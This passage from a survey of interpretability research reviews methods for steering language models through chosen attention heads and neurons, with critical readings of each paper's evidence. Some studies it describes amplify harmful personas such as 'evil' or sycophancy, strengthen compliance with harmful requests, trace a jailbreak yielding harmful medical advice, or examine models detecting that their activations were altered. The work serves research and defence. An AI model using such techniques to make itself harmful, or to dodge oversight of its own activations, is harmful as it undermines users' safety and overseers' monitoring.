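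They then compared two ways of choosing eight heads to push along that direction. Their re-implementation of inference-time intervention picks the heads with the most accurate probes, while COMPASS picks the heads where a push should affect the output most. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (a harder set).

| Heads steered | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B: GSM8K | Qwen3-4B: MATH-500 | Gemma-4-12B: GSM8K | Gemma-4-12B: MATH-500 |
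|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 42.4 | 76.2 | 55.2 | 49.4 | 68.4 |
| Most readable (inference-time intervention) | 73.8 | 23.6 | 71.9 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Largest predicted effect (COMPASS) | 83.7 | 45.2 | 89.8 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 |

The sharp falls on MATH-500 therefore come from steering the most readable heads. COMPASS raised accuracy on that test in all three models. (Elsewhere Dutta and colleagues give slightly lower unsteered scores, 40.8% for Llama and 53.8% for Qwen, which doesn't change the picture.)

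This could happen if a head's activity reflects how hard a question looks. That activity would predict whether the model answers correctly, so the head would score highly on a probe. But pushing the head towards "easy" doesn't make the problem easier, and may make the model answer before it has worked it out. Qwen's behaviour is consistent with this. When Dutta and colleagues steered its most readable heads, its average answer on MATH-500 shrank from 250 tokens to 56. Llama's and Gemma's answers got longer, so this can't be the whole explanation. The steering may also have been too strong, since they tested no strength below $\alpha = 8$ in this comparison.

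COMPASS scores a head by following its push to the output. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the frequencies of each possible first token in right and wrong answers. In the example Dutta and colleagues plot, right answers tended to begin with "To" (as in "To find the total...") and wrong ones with a dollar sign. With $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix, the score is

$$s_{l,h} = \left(\sigma_{l,h}\,\theta_{l,h}\, W_O^{l,h}\right)\cdot u, \qquad u = W_U^{\top}\,(p_+ - p_-)$$

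The term in brackets is the vector that one unit of steering strength adds to the residual stream, and $u$ is the direction in the stream that favours the openings of right answers. This is direct logit attribution applied to the steering vector instead of the head's normal output. This calculation leaves out the effects of later layers, so Dutta and colleagues compared heads only within a band of late layers. They chose the band and the steering strength using 300 separate questions.

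In control experiments on Llama, both the choice of heads and the steering direction mattered. On MATH-500, steering the chosen heads raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. On GSM8K, where the effect is larger, steering a single head raised accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, more than half the gain from steering eight heads.

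The paper's subtitle, about finding "where reasoning lives", goes further than this evidence. The band Dutta and colleagues selected was the last layer in Llama and the last two in Qwen. A change made in the last layer passes through at most one feed-forward block before it reaches the logits, so it acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. It makes the model more likely to start its answer with "To", and the model then writes a short derivation. Llama scores 83.4% on GSM8K when asked to reason step by step, almost exactly what it scores with COMPASS, although COMPASS uses fewer tokens. Dutta and colleagues don't report what happens if the model's answer is started with "To" without COMPASS.

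### Three heads for a persona

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, make the most detailed case that steering a few heads works better than steering the residual stream. They studied six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three relate to safety (evil, sycophancy and hallucination, or making up facts) and three to personality (humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically defeated character).

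For each persona, they used five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair asked for the trait and the other for ordinary helpful behaviour. They combined the prompts with 20 questions and averaged the model's activations over its answers. The persona vector is the average for the trait prompts minus the average for the ordinary prompts. One can compute this vector anywhere in the network, so they tracked how it changed from layer to layer.

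In both models, the persona vector in the residual stream drifted through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed much the same to the end. Steering the output of each attention and feed-forward block in turn increased the trait substantially only at these attention layers, except for hallucination in Qwen, where the effective layer was 19.

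To find the heads responsible within the layer, Izawa and colleagues defined a head contribution score. Let $d_i$ be the average output of head $i$ with the trait minus its average output without it. The layer's persona vector $P$ is the sum of what the heads contribute, and each head's score is the dot product of its own part with the whole:

$$P = \sum_i d_i W_O^i, \qquad s_i = \left(d_i W_O^i\right)\cdot P$$

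The scores add up to the squared length of $P$, so each one can be read as its head's share of the layer's persona vector. A head with a negative score writes against the persona. Calculating the scores requires only recorded activations, whereas the searches for capability heads described earlier need a hundred or more benchmark runs.

Three heads stood out in each model, which Izawa and colleagues call Style Modulation Heads. In Qwen they were heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20, except that hallucination depended on heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19. In Llama they were heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 for all six personas. At least one of the reported head numbers for Llama is wrong, because a layer has 32 heads but the lists for layer 14 include both a head 0 and a head 32. Steering any one of these heads increased the traits, but the most effective head varied by persona.

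The paper also tested whether the heads were necessary. With a system prompt asking for the persona, it zeroed the high-scoring heads in Qwen's layer 20, then layer 15, then layer 19. The trait score dropped sharply, while removing random heads, or high-scoring heads from two layers where steering had little effect, hardly changed it. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable throughout, and the instruction-following score held up after heads were removed from the first two layers. Because the full test removes heads from three layers, the paper's claim that only three heads "independently govern" personas rests more on the steering results than on ablation.

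### Why text collapses while test scores hold

Izawa and colleagues steered attention heads because steering the residual stream makes the text less coherent. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. In one example, a Qwen model with a humorous system prompt explains how to recycle household items. Without steering, its answer scored 78 for coherence and 88 for humour. When they added the humour vector to the residual stream, coherence fell to 46 at strength 1, 11 at strength 1.5 and 2 at strength 2, when the answer was largely the word "like". The humour score also fell, to 69 at strength 2.

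Steering changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the generated text was incoherent. Izawa and colleagues don't test why, but the exam's format suggests a reason. They steer the model only while it is responding, and a multiple-choice response can be a single letter. The model reads the question without steering and then only has to rank the correct option above the other three. An essay on recycling, by contrast, runs to hundreds of tokens. The model generates each one while being steered, then reads it as input for the next, so small errors accumulate.

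Other standard measures did little better. Perplexity measures how poorly a model, here the unsteered original, predicts a text. In Qwen it rose by similar amounts whether the vector amplified or suppressed a trait, although coherence collapsed much faster under amplification. This may be partly because text that repeats one word is easy to predict. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell modestly, but only after coherence had begun to fail. These results are a reason for caution about any intervention whose side effects were measured only with multiple-choice tests, including the head removals by Bair and colleagues.

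The proposed explanation for the collapse is that the residual stream contains everything the earlier layers have written, so a difference between two averages taken there includes information unrelated to the persona. Steering amplifies that information along with the trait. Steering at the heads where the persona arises should amplify less of it. This remains a hypothesis, supported by the better results of steering at heads rather than by direct measurement of the unrelated information.

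The coherence rating also has weaknesses. Three people agreed with the automatic judge on 92% of comparisons, but each comparison paired a score above 80 with one between 10 and 30, so the result is little evidence that the judge is reliable on smaller differences. The judge's instructions also allow a perfect coherence score only for answers without hallucinations, so successfully steering a model towards making things up may lower its score.

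### Five places to steer

Izawa and colleagues compared steering at five places: the residual stream after the feed-forward block, the residual stream after the attention block, the attention block's output before it joins the stream, the three selected heads, and those three heads together with the heads that write against the persona. At each place, they either added the persona vector under a neutral prompt to create the trait, or subtracted it under a prompt that asked for the trait to suppress it. They tried at least eleven strengths per place and averaged the best results that kept coherence at 80 or above.

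With six personas and two steering directions, each model had 12 conditions. Steering the three heads scored best in 11 of them for Qwen and 9 for Llama. The table below shows averages over the six personas, using the more conservative of Izawa and colleagues' two versions of the score. Higher is better in every column.

| Place steered | Qwen: create | Qwen: suppress | Llama: create | Llama: suppress |
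|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after feed-forward | 24 | 72 | 25 | 49 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29 | 79 | 31 | 63 |
| Whole attention output | 31 | 76 | 25 | 71 |
| Three heads | 39 | 88 | 36 | 92 |
| Three heads plus opposing heads | 28 | 77 | 18 | 61 |

Steering methods often add vectors to the residual stream after the feed-forward block, which was the worst place to add them in three of the four columns. Izawa and colleagues included the opposing heads in the hope that they would preserve coherence by restraining the persona, but steering them made the results worse.

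Steering the three heads worked best relative to the alternatives when suppressing a trait, where it beat all of them for all six personas in both models on the conservative score. The trait in these tests came from a system prompt, so the result shows that steering can override an instruction, but not that steering the same heads could remove a trait learned in training.

Creating traits was harder. In Llama, steering the three heads scored lower than steering the residual stream after attention on all three safety-related personas, with 38.5 against 56.3 for hallucination. Steering the heads towards harmful personas also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful answers involve more than style and depend partly on the circuits used for facts and for following instructions. For the evil persona, the conservative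 score for the three heads was only 2.3 out of 100 in Qwen and 6.1 in Llama, so steering them hardly ever made a neutral assistant both malicious and coherent. The same method reached 93 for the passionate persona in both models.

### Larger models spread the pattern

When Izawa and colleagues examined two larger models, they did not again find a single layer with three dominant heads. In Gemma-3-12B, steering the attention output strongly increased the traits at six layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks), three layers were effective, and the best one depended on the trait. Both models still had individual heads with a strong effect, but the contribution score identified them less reliably. In layer 24 of Gemma, for example, it singled out heads 7 and 8, but head 2 also worked.

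Izawa and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room to distribute a function over more layers, which would conflict with Bair and colleagues' suggestion that larger models localise capabilities more strongly. Neither claim has firm support. The two larger models here also differ from the smaller ones in design, for example in where Gemma rescales its activations and how its attention layers work, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. In Gemma, steering a whole attention layer didn't reduce coherence even at the strongest trait scores, so there was less of a problem for single-head steering to solve.

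### Turning heads up or down

Basile and colleagues, whose toxicity experiment appeared earlier, steered without a separate vector by multiplying the output of chosen heads by a single number, −1 to suppress a concept or 5 to enhance it. The direction comes from the heads' own output, so the developer only has to choose the heads.

The method for finding heads for a concept such as colour starts with a list of colour words, each of which has its own vector in the unembedding matrix. For each head, an algorithm picks the word vector that best matches the head's outputs over many prompts, fits the outputs with it, and repeats the process on what remains. After about 50 rounds, the head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen words explain.

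According to the paper's abstract, editing as few as 1% of heads can "reliably suppress or enhance" concepts. This is largely true for image captions. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes pictures, inverting eight heads (0.8% of the total) removed 73% of colour words and 90% of sentiment words, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 96% and 99% of its original value, respectively. With 16 colour heads inverted, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying eight heads by 5 produced about four times as many sentiment words. Suppressing quantity words took 16 heads, because inverting eight removed only 16% of them.

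Basile and colleagues had less success with toxicity, as a breakdown by number of heads shows. The figures are reductions in toxic outputs from Mistral-7B on two sets of prompts.

| Heads inverted | Share of all heads | RealToxicityPrompts | Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 33% | 32% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 34% | 51% |

With 0.8% of the heads, close to the 1% in the abstract, toxic outputs fell by only a sixth. On RealToxicityPrompts, the frequency of toxic words that weren't used to choose the heads did not fall at all. A simpler method, which chose eight heads by how strongly their outputs favoured toxic words on average, did slightly better on the other set (19%). The prompts were demanding, since those from RealToxicityPrompts came with an instruction not to say anything nice. Basile and colleagues report no measure of text quality for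 this experiment, so some of the reduction could reflect worse writing. The comparison with random heads makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because inverting important heads could damage the text more than inverting unimportant ones.

### Heads that switch a report on or off

Some models can sometimes detect that a researcher has altered their activations. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced this ability to two groups of attention heads. They gave a model ten labelled words and either added a concept vector to the residual stream at one of the words or changed nothing. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". The text was identical in both cases, so the model could detect the change only from its activations.

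They then searched the middle layers for 32 "gate heads" that determine whether the model reports a change, using activation patching rather than adding a vector to the heads. Copying the heads' outputs from an altered run into an unaltered one tests whether the heads are sufficient for a report, and copying them the other way tests whether the heads are necessary. The table shows how often each model gave the relevant answer before and after patching.

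| Model | Share of heads patched | Reports a change (nothing altered) | Answers "none" (activations altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.8% | 10.6% → 41.8% | 37.7% → 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 37.2% → 69.3% | 25.3% → 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.2% | 12.2% → 62.6% | 23.8% → 80.7% |

These effects are large, but patching controls the reports only partly. Qwen still answers "none" in most unaltered runs after patching, and Llama reports a change in over a third of such runs even without patching. Zou and colleagues also selected separate sets of heads for switching reports on and off, and in each model only 16 to 18 of the 32 heads appear in both.

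One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position the model names. Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with one word altered and the router heads' outputs from a run with a different word altered. The models named the position altered in the router heads' run in about 38% to 40% of trials, and the position altered in the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. Supplying the router heads' information while the gate heads were off did little to restore the reports. A few heads can therefore control one part of a behaviour without controlling the rest.

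Zou and colleagues settled on 32 heads by comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers. On validation data, the effects of the two groups did not separate clearly in all three models until the number of heads reached somewhere between 16 and 32. They selected the heads using digits as labels for the ten words, and the same heads worked with letters and number words, in order or shuffled. But they limited the main tests to concepts that the models were good at locating.

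The study is also relevant to steering, because the change that the models detected was a steering vector. Zou and colleagues note that a steered model may detect the change, and they propose monitoring the gate heads for signs of this. They have not yet tested whether the same heads are involved when a model comments on such a change unprompted.

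## Small sets of neurons that change behaviour

Neurons are a much finer unit than attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 448 neurons for every head, so changing a few neurons could alter one behaviour while leaving more of the model unchanged. Until recently most interpretability researchers doubted this would work, because a single neuron seemed to respond to many unrelated things.

### Why researchers set neurons aside

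The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things is one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. After studying a small language model, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* likewise states that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a combination of many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Switching off one neuron would then damage an arbitrary mixture of abilities.

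Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate models that re-express a network's activations as a larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They have to train a separate SAE for each place in the network, and each SAE reproduces the activations only approximately, so the features leave out some of the network's computation.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the case against neurons had rested on weak tools and on flaws in early image models. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started a project at OpenAI in 2023 that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) have one main job, another 7% have two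 related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many seemingly unrelated responses have a common origin. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Counting by pole also matters for control, because zeroing a neuron removes both poles and can therefore remove two jobs, even when each pole has one clear job.

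Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the judge simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

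### A circuit of about 200 neurons

A neuron can be easy to describe and still have little influence on the output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and the research lab Transluce looked for influence directly by asking how many neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" rather than "do". The researchers paired each sentence $x$ with a version $x'$ that needed the other verb form. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find the neurons and 40 to test them.

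Let $m$ be the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The attribution score of a neuron with activation $v$ is the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the effect that a change in activation has on $m$:

$$\text{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Arora and colleagues averaged this over the training pairs to score each neuron. A neuron scores highly if it responds to whether the subject is singular or plural and its response favours the right verb.

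An ordinary gradient describes the effect of a very small change and can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Arora and colleagues therefore used RelP, which takes the gradient from a simplified version of the model. This version keeps the nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the given sentence, so attention weights, for instance, don't respond to the change. RelP scores every neuron in a single backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients). Integrated gradients, the usual alternative, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations and took ten passes here.

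The circuit consists of the $k$ neurons with the highest scores. To test it, Arora and colleagues ran the original model with some neurons mean-ablated, and used two measures:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average score of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is its score with every neuron ablated. The score is $m(C)$ when only the circuit's neurons work normally, and $m(\bar{C})$ when only the other neurons do. Suppose the model scores 4 when intact and 1 with every neuron ablated. If the circuit alone scores 3.7, its faithfulness is (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.9. If the other neurons alone score 1.3, the circuit's completeness is (1.3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness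 of 0.

Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. A circuit of about 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's total, scored close to perfect on both. A circuit built from SAE features needs about as many features to do the same. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of a feed-forward block's summed output instead of the activations of the neurons that produce it. Switching to activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

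According to the abstract of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, about a hundred neurons are "enough to control model behaviour". The behaviour is a preference between two verb forms, which the ablations preserve or abolish. The circuit could include only neurons, so its sufficiency depends on attention heads that worked as usual. Both measures of the ablations' effect are ratios of averages, so sentences where the circuit overshoots can offset sentences where it falls short.

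There are far more connections between neurons than there are neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead of neurons, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic traced these steps in one of their own models using learned features. Arora and colleagues later repeated the analysis on the neurons of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 such questions.

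They had no contrasting sentence here, so they multiplied each neuron's full activation by its gradient. For Dallas, 257 neurons contributed at least 0.5% of the total value of the model's top five logits. They hand-picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The labels are approximate, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and one of the three "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un".

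They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fit the labels. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling the six "state" neurons did not change the top answer.

The strongest result for a single component comes from neuron 8079 in layer 23, which has the highest attribution score of the "say a capital" neurons. Arora and colleagues scaled it by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In more than half, scaling it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore has a consistent role across questions of this kind, as the last step from a state to its capital. Because all 50 questions follow one pattern, the test doesn't show whether the same edit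 would disturb the neuron's other uses.

Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. The 23 neurons in the Texas example were selected from 257, even though the question has a one-word answer.

In their follow-up, *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the grouping. They give each neuron a profile of which words in the prompt raise its activation and which possible outputs it then promotes or suppresses. An algorithm groups neurons with similar profiles (a person still sets the number of groups), and language models write and score descriptions of the groups. Arora and colleagues used the system to find groups responsible for a jailbreak that gets Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful medical advice, and steering these groups changed the behaviour.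 This behaviour is closer to a safety problem than choosing a verb form, though the test still used a chosen set of prompts.

*ADAG* also casts doubt on older neuron descriptions, which typically rely on the text around the point where a neuron fires. In a random sample of 128 neurons per layer, the preceding eight tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the causes were increasingly far back in the text.

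### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked whether a small set of neurons signals that a model is hallucinating. They put questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, to six models and sampled ten answers per question. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, leaving out any where it said it didn't know. GPT-4o then marked the words in each reply that gave the answer itself, such as a name or a date.

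For each neuron they measured the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, relative to the length of everything its feed-forward block adds. In the notation used earlier, for neuron $u$ at token $i$, this is

$$c_{i,u} = \frac{\lVert n_{i,u}\, w_u \rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_{u'} n_{i,u'}\, w_{u'} \big\rVert}$$

They averaged $c_{i,u}$ over the answer words and, separately, over the other words of the reply. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer words of false replies from everything else. Like the Lasso that Bair and colleagues used on heads, the regression has a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". Gao and colleagues chose the penalty's strength so that the regression predicted well and the model still did well on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed.

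The table shows the percentage of answers that classifiers correctly labelled as true or false, using either H-Neurons or the same number of random neurons. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions. The last column is for questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | Share of neurons selected | TriviaQA: random / selected | BioASQ: random / selected | Invented things: random / selected |
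|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 61.7 / 78.4 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 61.1 / 81.0 | 52.8 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 62.0 / 76.9 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 65.2 / 83.6 | 61.8 / 72.0 | 58.2 / 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 56.1 / 70.1 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 68.4 / 82.7 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

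In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons (0.002% of the total, or about nine) do much better than chance on real questions, but worse than both chance and randomly chosen neurons on questions about invented things. In the other five models, the selected neurons beat the random ones on every test. With 70% to 84% accuracy on TriviaQA, the selected neurons are useful as a warning sign but would give the wrong result for many individual answers.

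Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3 while the models answered four kinds of prompt: questions with a false premise (about a cat's feathers, for example), questions accompanied by misleading text, challenges to a correct answer, and requests for harmful help. Amplifying the neurons generally made the models go along with all four, and suppressing them made the models resist more.

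How the neurons were chosen helps explain why the effect is so broad. The training set left out replies such as "I don't know", so every false reply in it was one where the model answered a question without knowing the answer. A neuron that is active in these cases may reflect the decision to answer anyway rather than the falsity of the answer. Gao and colleagues take this view. They call the underlying tendency over-compliance, meaning that the model satisfies the request at the expense of truth or safety, and regard hallucination as one form of it.

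The effect is consistent in direction but modest in size. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, the rise over the whole range is roughly nine points for the smaller models and seven for the larger ones. Some curves are not straight lines. Gemma-3-4B, for example, gave in to challenges more often as the factor first rose, and then less often.

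Less compliance isn't always an improvement. Gao and colleagues measured compliance with misleading text by accuracy on FaithEval, a benchmark that scores a model on how well it follows the passage it is given. A developer whose product answers questions about customers' documents would want high scores. Gao and colleagues write in one caption that the neurons "causally control" over-compliance, but they conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons "proves insufficient for effective control", because a usable method has to reduce hallucination without making the model less helpful.

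The same neurons also predicted hallucination in the base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In most of the models, that later training changed these neurons' weights less than those of the average neuron. The tendency to hallucinate therefore seems to come from the original training on text.

### Interventions inside attention heads

Gao and colleagues chose neurons by what they predict and scaled them all by the same factor. *COMPASS*, described earlier, showed that choosing attention heads by prediction can go badly wrong. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses components by their effect on the output and sets a separate intervention strength for each.

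Ernst and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one number in the output vector of an attention head, not an MLP neuron. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers, so the model has 147,456 of these neurons. Their method, DSI, changes a chosen number of them at the last token of the prompt. They report that changing between 1 and 64 is typically enough to make the model perform a task, and 64 is about 0.04% of Qwen3-8B's total.

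DSI begins with two sets of prompts for a task such as translating English words into French. One set gives ten worked examples and the other gives none. For each coordinate, Ernst and colleagues calculate $a'$, its average value with examples minus its average value without. They multiply this by a gradient much like the one in RelP, and take the $n$ coordinates with the largest expected effect as a starting point. An optimiser then adjusts both the choice of coordinates and a strength $s$ for each:

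$$\min_{s}\; \mathcal{L}(s \odot a') \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ non-zero entries in } s$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on prompts without examples, measured after shifting each coordinate by its strength times its difference. The optimiser takes up to 50 steps and recalculates the expected effects at each one, so it can correct for changes that interfere with each other.

Such interference is common. In Llama-3.2-3B, some of the 16 coordinates predicted to help most on the French task lowered the logit of the correct word when shifted alone. When Ernst and colleagues shifted two coordinates in different layers together, they got the best result by using a different strength for each.

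The DSI tests covered 12 tasks. In six, the answer is in the prompt (for example, picking the fruit from a list of words), and in the other six the model has to supply it (for example, naming a country's capital). The table gives average accuracy in per cent on prompts without examples. Function vectors, an established method, add the averaged outputs of selected heads to the residual stream, here at the best layer for each task.

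| Method | Answer supplied: Llama-3.2-3B | Answer supplied: Qwen3-8B | Answer supplied: Gemma-3-4B | Answer in prompt: Llama-3.2-3B | Answer in prompt: Qwen3-8B | Answer in prompt: Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 4 | 1 | 28 | 3 | 12 |
| Function vector | 57 | 33 | – | 63 | 43 | – |
| 64 coordinates, no refinement | 66 | 53 | 72 | 73 | 65 | 74 |
| 64 coordinates, DSI | 89 | 87 | 86 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
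| 2,560 to 4,096 coordinates, DSI | 90 | 89 | 89 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Using 40 or more times as many coordinates hardly improved the result, and 4 to 32 were enough for many tasks. With 64 coordinates, refinement added 14 to 34 points. Not all of that gain came from modelling interactions, because the version without refinement also had to use the same strength for every coordinate.

The comparison with function vectors favours DSI because DSI optimises its settings for each task, while function vectors are plain averages over heads chosen for their effect across many tasks. The test is also narrow because it scores only the first token of the answer. The models could already do these tasks when given ten examples, so the intervention brings out an ability that a longer prompt would also bring out.

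Ernst and colleagues also restricted DSI to a single layer, a third of the way through the network. This worked well with 64 or more coordinates, but with fewer it did much worse than spreading them over many layers. More than one set of coordinates can therefore produce the same behaviour, and finding one such set doesn't show that the model normally relies on that set.

### Neurons as steering vectors

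Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers should judge a neuron by both what makes it fire and the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. Anthropic published the post and its companion in November 2026.

One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. It fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

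Suppressing a neuron with one clear output can still have unwanted side effects. Suppressing neuron 2760 to stop a model from naming the hacking tool would also weaken its support for the right answer about the Gospel.

Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to alter many neurons before a model stopped recalling a fact correctly. Most of these neurons represent ideas related to the fact, so they show how the model recalls it, but the model can usually do without any single one. This is the OR gate from the medical-advice example on a larger scale. The capital neuron that Arora and colleagues found is not necessarily a counterexample, because the question itself leads the model to a strong rival answer, the name of the state, and a small shift may be enough to put that answer first.

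The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons as tools for detection and steering. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, without training or labelled examples, using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and a readout of what their output vectors promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. When used as steering vectors, they changed a model's behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models, and provided evidence that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

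The steering result is good evidence that neurons supply useful directions, but not that the chosen neurons normally produce the behaviour, because adding a neuron's vector to the residual stream works whether or not the neuron was active. In an extreme case, the *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and down and asked the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. But the pushes were up to 1.25 times as long as the whole residual stream vector, so the replies show the effect of very large shifts, not what governs the model's self-description in normal use.

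### Few neurons for a token or few for a behaviour

Goodfire's claim that neurons are sparse is about how few of them a model needs for each token, not about steering. Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that process it in each layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

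*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how this varies with model size. It took the 2.9% rise as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep for each token to stay within it. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs to keep about 20 times as many. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, in which every token passes through every neuron.

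| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

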